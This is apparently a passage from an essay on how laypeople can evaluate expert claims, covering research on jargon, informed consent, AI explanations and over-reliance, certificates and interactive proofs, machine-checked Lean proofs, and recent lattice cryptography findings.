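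Nguyen calls it a paradox that people need experts because experts understand what they do not, but then limit experts to reasons that everyone can understand. An oncologist might feel the same pressure. Suppose a formula gives a dose of 600 milligrams, but she has the impression, from how slowly the patient crossed the room, that 500 would be safer. If she has to convince the patient or an administrator, she may choose 600 because the formula is easier to explain than her impression.

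Metzen replies that such objections apply only to some kinds of transparency. She distinguishes disclosing information, making it accessible to a particular audience (which she calls publicity), and being accountable to people who can criticise and expect a response. She thinks Nguyen's objection concerns publicity. She is writing about scientists who disclose their values, but the distinction applies to physicians as well. It does not remove the problem with the patient's request, though, because a stack of trial reports would only be disclosure, and an explanation that the patient can follow is publicity.

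A better reply starts from an exception that Nguyen makes. He mainly criticizes schemes in which a rushed and inexpert public assesses experts, often using simple metrics. He accepts that medicine is different in one respect, because patients know best what they value in their own health. When the violinist says that she would give up some effectiveness to protect her hands, she is supplying part of what the oncologist needs to judge well, rather than distorting the oncologist's judgment. Nguyen also grants that transparency exposes incompetence, corruption and bias.

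The oncologist who chose 600 because it was easier to explain made the mistake of doing only what she could convincingly justify. A physician can explain her decisions without accepting that restriction. She can give the formula, say that she still wants to start at 500, and admit that this is a judgment based on experience. Some pressure to persuade the patient will remain, because the patient has to consent. There is little reason to add to it by judging the dose by whether the patient is convinced, since a novice's conviction is such weak evidence that the dose is right. Other oncologists are better placed to question the physician's impression. Nguyen thinks that oversight by fellow experts does less damage, although the patient then has to trust them too.

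Patients also don't all need the same explanation. *Glass Hospitals*, an article on trust in medical experts, rejects a general norm of transparency and defends interpretation tailored to the particular patient. With the violinist, a doctor might spend ten minutes on numbness in the fingers and not mention the area under a curve.

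## What do experiments show about explanations given to novices?

A convincing explanation should raise a patient's confidence only to the extent that she accepts right explanations more often than wrong ones. Experimenters can measure this difference by showing people answers that the experimenters know to be right or wrong. Many have instead measured how satisfying people find an explanation, or how confident it makes them. But a patient who finds her physician's explanation satisfying and feels sure of the dose may still be no better at telling a right dose from a wrong one.

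### Jargon and crushed candy

Some candy gives off light when crushed. Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, asked people to rate explanations of this and other phenomena. One explanation was circular: "Because candy is crushed, this can result in visible light." A second version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves. Leptons are a family of particles that includes the electron, but the added words don't explain why crushing candy would make them collide or why a collision would produce light. Participants still rated circular explanations with added jargon 0.68 points more satisfying than plain ones, though no easier to understand. In a third version, replacing ordinary words with jargon while keeping the length the same raised satisfaction by 0.40 points and lowered comprehensibility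 by 0.48.

In nine experiments with 6,698 participants, Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were circular. When an explanation already gave every step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no detectable difference to satisfaction, and replacing ordinary words with jargon reduced it. Cruz and Lombrozo think that laypeople notice the gap in a circular explanation but assume that the unfamiliar terms fill it. Participants did report fewer gaps in circular explanations that contained jargon. Jargon also made the writer seem more expert, but it had this effect in complete explanations too, so respect for the writer cannot account for the difference.

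In one experiment, participants still preferred circular explanations with jargon to plain ones when the researchers replaced real terms with invented words, such as "dryholysis" for "hydrolysis". Real terms may have the same effect on a patient. If a physician says a patient needs 600 milligrams "because that achieves the target area under the curve" but doesn't explain why that target is the right one, the patient may be satisfied just because of the jargon.

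Jargon impresses people less after they try to explain the matter themselves. After participants wrote their own explanations, their satisfaction with the circular explanations that contained jargon fell by 0.42 points, while satisfaction with the plain ones rose by 0.13. Jargon also impressed participants less after a follow-up question that they could have answered only if they had been given a complete explanation. A patient could try this by explaining to a relative why she needs 600 milligrams. If she gets stuck, she learns that she does not understand the explanation, but not whether the dose is wrong. Cruz and Lombrozo did not test whether participants became better at telling true explanations from false ones.

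### Easy articles and videos

Plain language can also make novices overconfident. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment in which Lisa Scharrer and her colleagues gave 73 German participants four scenarios. In each, a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, for example that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each participant read two real articles from sources for medical experts and two from the popular press, and rated both kinds as credible. But after reading the popular articles, participants agreed more with the claims, felt more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Psychologists call this the easiness effect.

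Scharrer's team suggests that technical detail reminds readers how complex a subject is. If so, a popular article can make readers overconfident even when everything in it is true.

This is consistent with the finding about jargon. The articles reported actual research, and jargon had no advantage in Cruz and Lombrozo's complete explanations either. A reader might also be impressed by "charged leptons" yet feel less able to judge the matter herself.

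In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) tested the easiness effect with videos. They showed four animated summaries of psychology studies to each of 179 university students, none of whom studied psychology. Some students heard the original scientific abstracts and others heard plain-language versions. The plain versions were easier to understand, and students who heard them found the studies more credible and were more confident that they could evaluate them. About half the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining the easiness effect and how to counteract it, but this made no difference to their ratings.

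The students' extra confidence may have been partly deserved, since they had understood more, but Salzmann and colleagues did not check how well anyone evaluated the studies. Plain language did not reduce the students' interest in finding out more, which was equal across all four groups, according to the University of Cologne's *Simplified science communication via videos tempt people to overestimate their ability*. Wanting to read more is not the same as wanting to ask an expert, but the result is a reason to doubt that easy explanations always stop people from inquiring further.

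Some earlier experiments come closer to testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones. Salzmann and colleagues describe one in which Scharrer's team gave people false but plausible scientific claims, some with a warning that fact-checkers disputed them. The warnings made readers more sceptical and more inclined to consult an expert, but they still found the false claims more persuasive in easy texts than in difficult ones. Another experiment found this easiness effect only when the claims agreed with what participants already believed. Other researchers have found that references and details about methods make a text more credible, so an easier text is not always more convincing.

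### What patients understand after giving consent

Patients often fail to take in an explanation. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies that tested what people understood about clinical trials that they or their children had been asked to join. Participants best understood that taking part was voluntary and that they were free to withdraw. Results for randomisation (assigning treatments by chance) ranged from 10% to 96% correct. In a study of a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, only 7% understood the side effects. In an American study of 50 cancer patients, only 20% understood that the benefits of the treatment were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks.

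Patients can also feel well informed without being so. In one of the studies, 51.4% of 105 rheumatology patients in Argentina rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed high knowledge when researchers tested them. *Any progress in informed consenting for cancer treatment?* describes a similar gap at a cancer centre. Patients there generally felt well informed, but a substantial proportion could not properly state the aims of their treatment or their diagnosis, for which some wrote only "cancer".

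These tests partly measure memory, since one study questioned patients up to five years after they gave consent. Patients may do better with the text in front of them. In an Italian study, patients could look for the answers in the consent form, and everyone in one group answered correctly about the risks. Participants in a Romanian study, *Understanding Informed Consent*, had a more favourable result, scoring 6.81 out of 8 on average, but the questions were about a standardised scenario and the researchers had no validated threshold for a good score.

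A patient who cannot recall her diagnosis cannot judge an argument based on it. Even a perfect score on a comprehension test would not show that a patient can evaluate what she has understood.

### Fok and Weld's thesis

AI researchers have more often tested whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. In a typical experiment, an AI system recommends an answer, some participants also see an explanation, and all participants then choose an answer. People often become more accurate with this help, but this may only be because the system is right more often than they are and the explanation persuades them to follow it.

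Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) look for cases in which a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone. They argue that explanations make this possible only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. An explanation that faithfully describes how the system reached its answer may be useful to an engineer, but it does not help someone decide whether that particular answer is right.

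Their review lists 29 results. In 21 of them, the explanations did not let people verify the system's answers, and the person and system together did not outperform the better of the two working alone. Most of these explanations showed which features had influenced the system's output, such as a prediction of whether a defendant would reoffend. In three more results, the person and system together did outperform either alone, but they also did so when people saw only the system's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

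That leaves five successes. Two involved trivia questions and questions people could check against Wikipedia, and two involved multiple-choice questions people worked on interactively with the system. In the fifth, people had to decide whether a maze had a way out, and the system highlighted a path they could follow themselves.

The table fits the thesis suspiciously well. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the experiments' results had been published, and they concede that verifiability comes in degrees. Knowing that an explanation had succeeded could have made them more likely to classify it as verifiable. Experiments published since then are a better test of the thesis.

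### Later exceptions and near-exceptions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first gave 27 people visual puzzles in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. Participants answered alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and a third time after seeing its explanation. Seeing the answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a five-point scale. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose to 3.81, although their accuracy was no better, at 48.8%.

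The same researchers got a very different result with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They gave 80 participants ten questions each, of which the system answered six correctly. People who saw only the system's answers scored 48.5%. Those who also saw explanations by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, scored 72.5%, above the system's own 60%. When the system was wrong, people who saw explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who saw none.

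This supports Fok and Weld's thesis if LSAT explanations are checkable. They probably are, because everything needed to answer the question is on the page, so a careful reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. Yet explanations written by human experts raised the score only to 55.5%, so being able to check an answer in principle is not enough. The groups were also small, at 20 people each, and nobody answered the LSAT questions without AI help, so the experiment does not show whether people with explanations did better than they would have alone.

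An LSAT question also differs from the carboplatin dose in requiring no specialist knowledge. It is closer to the arithmetic in the physician's explanation, the part the patient could already check.

Several experiments suggest that people judge AI answers better when they have something besides the explanation to check. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while clickable sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Before the experiment, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT. In 11 cases, a person reached the right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of those the person had checked sources.

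*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people check AI-generated answers against a reference document. People who saw the most relevant passages judged the answers about as well as those who saw the whole document, and worked faster. People who saw a language model's explanation were also fast, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

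*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a partial exception, a user study in which explanations did not increase over-reliance. But participants could also open passages of evidence, and 64% opened both passages for every claim. Their comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Explanations may do less harm to people who can check them against a source they can assess. Almost anyone can confirm a date from an encyclopedia passage, but a patient cannot tell from a trial report whether the result applies to her.

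### Longer and more fluent explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people across several experiments how likely a language model's answers were to be right. In three of the experiments, each participant saw long explanations for some questions (the median was between 64 and 115 words, depending on the model) and, for others, only a short sentence giving the answer and a level of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers.

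Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured how often a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgment 1. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a short sentence, which the researchers treat as no real difference. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.6. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored between 0.75 and 0.78.

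So the models had useful information about their reliability, but their explanations did not include it. When the wording reflected the model's internal probability, with phrases such as "I am not sure", people were better at judging the answers. This helped them decide how much to believe an answer, but not find a better one. The models in these experiments are old, and newer ones may express doubt differently. An older paper, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), also found that people who received explanations or retrieved passages were too confident in their wrong judgments.

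Training may make the problem worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two small language models through successive stages of training, including preference optimisation, which teaches a model to produce the kind of response that people or other raters prefer. The judges were mostly other AI models. On a set of school arithmetic problems, they failed to catch some wrong answers when they saw the answer alone. One model's explanations enabled them to catch 71.7% of these errors before preference optimisation and 60.2% afterwards. Across seven models, the more accurate ones tended to give explanations that were less helpful for catching such errors.

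AI judges are an imperfect substitute for people, but Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 undergraduates, and their verdicts agreed moderately well with those of the AI judges. The undergraduates judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. They could do much of the mathematics themselves, so they had less to gain from an explanation than a novice would.

People may also judge an explanation by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers inserted errors into the step-by-step explanations that participants saw. Participants often missed the errors, and their trust in the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer. A patient who hopes to avoid a higher dose might be similarly uncritical of an explanation for a lower one.

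### How often do people accept wrong answers?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) designed their experiment for people roughly in the patient's position. They recruited high-school graduates, who knew some science but could not be expected to solve problems from a very difficult engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight AI answers, four of them right. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of four things: the model's long working (its "reasoning trace"), a summary of it, an explanation with arguments for the answer, or one with arguments both for and against it.

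We can use the experimental results to calculate how far a novice should revise her confidence. The ratio in the table is the chance that she accepts a right answer divided by the chance that she accepts a wrong one. The last column shows the revised confidence of someone who starts out 80% confident in a source and then finds its answer convincing.

| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio | 80% becomes |
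|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 82% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 84% |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 84% |
| Full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 85% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 85% |

Finding an answer convincing was weak evidence in every group. At best, it would justify an increase of about five percentage points.

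In Palod and colleagues' experiment, seeing the full working helped people recognise right answers but did not help them catch wrong ones. People who saw it accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. Participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full working and 46.7% without any explanation. These figures do not quite support the paper's conclusion that the full working and the one-sided argument were persuasive but not informative, making people accept answers whether or not they were right. Only the group that saw both sides accepted noticeably fewer wrong answers. Each group had just 25 people, so even that difference could be chance.

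Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83.0% of the time) and the full working least often (56.5%). When they found the full working helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged correctly 55.8% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged correctly 66.7% of the time, mostly because they rejected wrong answers. Similarly, a patient may learn more from an explanation she finds poor than from one that satisfies her.

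Experiments like this cannot show what happens over a long relationship. The participants judged a few answers from a system they had no history with, in a single session and with little at stake. Kim and colleagues never told participants during the tasks which answers were right. A patient who sees the same oncologist for years might learn how he sounds when he is unsure, which would make his explanations more informative to her. She might also come to like him and stop listening critically. The experimenters chose how often the system would be wrong, usually about half the time. People who use a much more reliable system may rarely see a mistake, and these experiments do not show whether they would still look for one.

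### Laypeople, medical students and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues compared laypeople with physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026). The 623 laypeople each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or an ordinary mole. An AI system gave them its diagnosis, which was right for ten of the 12. Some saw only the diagnosis and the system's confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the image, similar photographs or a written explanation by a language model.

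AI help raised the laypeople's average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Written explanations made people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. With an explanation, their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the system was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong, compared with a gain of 8.6 points and a loss of 14.6 when they saw only the diagnosis and confidence. According to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, vague or generic explanations were more convincing.

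Written explanations still produced the largest overall improvement in accuracy, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone, because the system was usually right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, a written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the system was wrong. If people reacted the same way to systems of any quality, written explanations would increase overall accuracy for any system that was right more than about 58% of the time, even if they made no one better at noticing its mistakes.

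The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised this by 21.5 percentage points, and wrong AI diagnoses hardly affected their accuracy. Written explanations helped them no more than the diagnosis alone, and perhaps less. But their confidence matched their accuracy better with written explanations than without AI help, so for physicians, too, an explanation can affect confidence and accuracy differently.

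The physicians were right only 11.5% of the time to begin with, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much, and the result doesn't show that they resist it. Because the two tasks were not comparable, Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. A larger share of the students than of the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on cases where the system was right. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes this as evidence that resistance grows with clinical experience.

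The comparison is fairer, but the measure is still imperfect. Each participant saw only two or three cases in which the system was wrong. A student who ignored the system but misdiagnosed all of them would count as deferential, just like one who copied its answers. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect diagnostic skill rather than deference.

Xu's account of the difference is still plausible. He told Columbia DBMI that an expert can compare an explanation with what she already knows, while for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". One would expect this if a novice cannot assess the explanation's steps.

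With written explanations, the share of even the physicians who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the system's diagnosis before making their own, although final accuracy across all kinds of explanation did not differ significantly between the two orders. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the system's. A patient who has no idea how much carboplatin she needs could not protect herself this way.

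## Which expert claims can a novice confirm without becoming an expert?

A novice who doesn't know the answer to a question can sometimes still check an expert's answer, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding one.

### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If she divides by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, she will succeed on the 23rd attempt, at 83. If an expert tells her that 8,051 = 83 × 97, she can confirm it with one multiplication. The gap in difficulty between finding the factors and checking them widens as the numbers grow. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover them from the product.

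Fok and Weld use mazes to show when an explanation lets a person verify an AI system's answer, though their review found that explanations seldom do. If the system's answer is only that a maze has a way out, she must solve the maze herself, ignore the answer or trust it blindly. If the system also highlights a path, she can trace it, and she has to solve the maze herself only when that path fails. She can therefore do better with the system than without it, even if it makes more mistakes than she does.

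The pair of factors and the highlighted path are both certificates, which are extra information that makes an answer easy to check even when it was hard to find. Computer scientists use certificates to define NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check one by looking at each link once.

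Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow the search for a solution must be. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this does not establish that P equals NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Whether or not P equals NP, a novice can benefit from certificates. For example, computers already solve mazes easily, but a highlighted path still helps a person who would need an hour to find one.

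The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". Fok and Weld note that a highlighted path that runs through a wall does not show that the maze has no way out. A "no" needs its own certificate, which for a maze drawn on paper is an unbroken line of wall separating the entrance from the exit. Nobody knows a short certificate that would work for every network that cannot be coloured with three colours.

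A certificate is much stronger evidence than a convincing explanation because it does not matter who supplied it. A path that reaches the exit is good even if a liar highlighted it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, finding an answer convincing would at best have raised a novice's confidence from 80% to about 85%. Suppose instead that a novice traces paths, accepting 99% of the good ones and, through carelessness, 1% of the broken ones. When she accepts a path, her confidence in it should rise from 80% to 99.7%.

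### Confirming an ability one lacks

A novice can sometimes confirm that an expert has an ability that she lacks completely. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend says he can tell them apart because one is red and the other green. She shows him one in each hand, puts both behind her back, and chooses at random whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them.

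If the expert can see the difference, he will be right every time. If he is guessing, he has an even chance of being right in each round, so his chance of getting every round right is 1 in 1,024 over 10 rounds and 1 in 1,048,576 over 20. Even if the novice initially thought there was only a one-in-a-thousand chance that he was telling the truth, 20 correct answers should leave her about 99.9% confident that he is.

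However, she has confirmed only that he can tell the balls apart, not what he told her about their colours. He may have noticed a scratch on one of them and be wrong about the colours. To confirm that he was using colour, she would have to rule out every other difference between the balls.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff gave tests like this a mathematical form in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, first presented in 1985. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has limited computing power but can toss coins. An honest prover should almost always succeed if the claim is true, and any prover, even a dishonest one, should almost always fail if it is false. The same paper introduced zero-knowledge proofs, from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. The colour-blind woman's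 test works this way, since each correct answer tells her only whether she swapped the balls, which she already knew.

Interactive proofs can also confirm claims for which nobody knows a certificate. Suppose an expert says that no renumbering of the points in one network would turn it into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, shuffles its numbers and asks the expert which one it was. If the expert's claim is wrong, the shuffled network could equally well have come from either, and the expert can only guess. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson devised this test soon after the first paper appeared.

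These tests need a precisely stated claim, because the verifier must know what a prover could not do if the claim were false. They also need a challenge that the prover cannot predict. If the woman swapped the balls in every second round, or stood in front of a mirror, her friend could pass without seeing any difference between the balls. She must also be able to check his answers, which she can do only because she did the swapping.

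A patient cannot easily test an oncologist by asking questions about dosing, because she doesn't already know the answers. A dinner guest could test a wine connoisseur by pouring from two bottles in random order. If the connoisseur passed, the guest would know that he could tell the wines apart, but not whether he was right about which was better.

### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof resembles a certificate, since following a proof is usually easier than discovering it. But most people cannot follow a research proof any better than they can assess a clinical trial. With a proof checker such as Lean, a computer checks the proof instead. Someone writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows the rules of logic. Mathematicians skip obvious steps when writing for one another, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s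 Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include them all.

People can confirm a proof they do not fully understand. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team did this with a theorem by Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who still had "some small lingering doubts" about his proof. The team members were mathematicians, but in principle a novice could also install Lean and run it on a finished proof.

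In practice, a novice may need a very large computer to check a proof. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, describes checking Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's computer ran out of memory, and he succeeded only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Most novices would have to take someone's word that the check had succeeded.

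A novice would also have to trust that the formal statement matches the headline. Fermat's Last Theorem is that if n is at least 3, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The Xena post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so the mistake would be discovered. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If the author had accidentally required c to be smaller than a, the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept a proof of it, even though that proof would not establish Fermat's Last Theorem.

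An expert in Lean can spot such mistakes in a two-line statement, but some statements are far longer. The Xena post mentions a theorem classifying the basic building blocks of finite symmetry groups, whose Lean statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. He also looked at 290 results that OpenAI had released with Lean code and found that in about 38, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

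Small projects have this problem too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an audit of the 26 Lean files behind that website's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, yet 13 statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved.

The software can also be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the disproof exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of the report.

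Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble, because he knew of none that had caught an error a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura, who created Lean, reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several other mistakes in Lean's kernel and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. This is some evidence that a second checker helps, although people had gone looking for those mistakes.

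The software has since become more trustworthy. In October, Lean began to include con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the checker and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. Some trust is still necessary, because the official kernel checked that proof, the proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the compiler could contain bugs. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), mathematicians used con-leche in November to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A novice now probably has more reason to worry about a mistranslated statement than about a faulty kernel.

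### The lattice cryptography results

Even a correctly translated and checked theorem may not answer the question a novice cares about. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published papers containing a theoretical attack that unreleased Claude models had discovered. The attack targets encryption standards meant to withstand future quantum computers. These standards rely on lattices, high-dimensional grids in which a secret is easy to find with the right key and very hard to find without it.

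Anthropic released four papers with Lean proofs. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) warns that the formal proofs do not match every published claim, and that a theoretical improvement is not necessarily a practical attack. Most readers wanted to know whether their data was safe, which they could not determine using Lean.

A newly formed panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published an answer the same day. It has 21 members, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026). CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation against the current American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical.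 Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

The theorem is compatible with this because it concerns what happens as one of the system's dimensions, n, grows. With the number of components fixed, the attack's running time is at most about n raised to the power of some constant times log n. The standards keep n at 256, whose logarithm to base 2 is 8. If the constant were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴, which a large computing centre could manage on ordinary machines. If it were 100, the attack would take 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ steps, a number with more than 1,900 digits. The formula for the running time is the same in both cases, so CIRG's members had to optimise the attack and estimate the resources it needed, with some help from AI models.

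They also had to judge what might happen next. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but does not know whether the improvements will threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-resistant encryption, at the highest security level each application can support. Anthropic said the results had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that the standards use. On 3 December NIST (2026), the American agency that publishes the standards, said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards' security. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise wrote that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. A novice who accepts any of this relies on testimony, although the theorem behind it has a machine-checked proof.

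Claims that a code is secure are especially hard to confirm. Someone who can break a code can prove it by decrypting a message that a novice chose, but nobody can give the novice a similar proof that no feasible attack exists. Confidence in a code comes largely from skilled people trying to break it and failing. Anthropic found no better attack, quantum or otherwise, on mainstream systems built from unstructured lattices, which lack the algebraic structure that the new attack exploits. CIRG treats this and other findings in the same papers as evidence that those systems are secure, but the current standards use structured lattices. CIRG also asks AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent.

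The same week, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had told American officials about other discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The officials said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the public had even less to check than with the previous claim. If one of the discoveries were a fast way to factor large numbers, the company could demonstrate it without revealing the method. Anyone could have a computer multiply two secret primes, send the company the product and see whether it replied with the primes.

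### Why most expert claims have no certificate

Fok and Weld list medicine among the fields in which AI explanations usually do not allow verification. A physician's explanation does not allow it either. When she says that a drug regimen is right for a patient, she is comparing what will happen on those drugs with what would happen on others, and the patient can observe only one of these outcomes. Some medical predictions can be checked later, but only after the patient has had the treatment.

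A path through a maze still leads to the exit whatever else one learns about the maze, but a fact such as the patient's muscle loss can undo the argument for a carboplatin dose. To certify the dose, the physician would have to show that no such fact remained undiscovered. The physician cannot do this, just as a cryptographer cannot certify that no attack exists.

Many legal and policy claims are also too imprecise to test. A court may have to decide whether a driver took reasonable care, or a government whether a tax is worth its costs. Someone could define "reasonable" or "worth" exactly and derive a conclusion from the definition, but people who disagreed about the case would then disagree about the definition. They would object that it doesn't capture the original claim, as a mathematician might object that a Lean statement doesn't correctly express Fermat's Last Theorem.

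A novice can check some parts of these claims. A patient can redo the multiplication in her dose and check that the name on the infusion bag is hers. A voter can add up the columns in a budget and check whether a figure quoted by a minister appears in the cited study. Fok and Weld make an exception for such cases because a passage from a trusted source can let people verify a factual answer. But the source has to be trustworthy, and a correct quotation may come from a bad study.

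Experts can make more of their claims checkable with little effort, for example by giving page numbers or handing over the laboratory report. Suppose a lawyer tells a tenant that her eviction is invalid because the landlord gave too little notice. If he shows her the clause in the lease and the date on the letter, she can count the days herself. She still has to take his word that no later law changed the notice period and that a court will not excuse the landlord's mistake.

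## Can the novice judge the expert instead of the claim?

Most medical advice comes without a certificate, so a patient who wants grounds for believing it may have to assess the physician instead. The need is most obvious when two physicians disagree. Suppose Dr Allen recommends carboplatin with paclitaxel, while Dr Brook recommends carboplatin alone because he thinks the patient is too frail for both drugs. The patient has no opinion that she would trust. Being generally entitled to believe what others tell her would not help, because, as Goldman points out, she might then be entitled to believe either doctor, but she cannot believe both.

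Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge experts: how they argue, whether other experts agree with them, what credentials and standing they have, what interests or biases they have, and how often they have been right before. He thinks past success may be the best of these, but a patient who has just met two oncologists may know nothing about their records, in which case she has to start with the other four.

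### How the experts argue

Suppose Dr Allen and Dr Brook discuss the case in front of the patient. Dr Allen answers every reason Dr Brook gives for leaving out paclitaxel, but Dr Brook cannot answer Dr Allen's reasons for including it. The patient cannot tell whether Dr Allen's answers are good. Goldman thinks she may still infer that Dr Allen knows more, because this would best explain how the discussion went. She may then infer that Dr Allen is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification because it depends on a judgment about Dr Allen rather than about paclitaxel.

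Both inferences can fail. Dr Allen may have done better because she has had the same argument in front of a hundred patients, and the more knowledgeable doctor can still be wrong about this patient. Goldman regards quick and smooth replies as a much weaker sign of expertise than having an answer at all. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing manner, as in adversarial courts.

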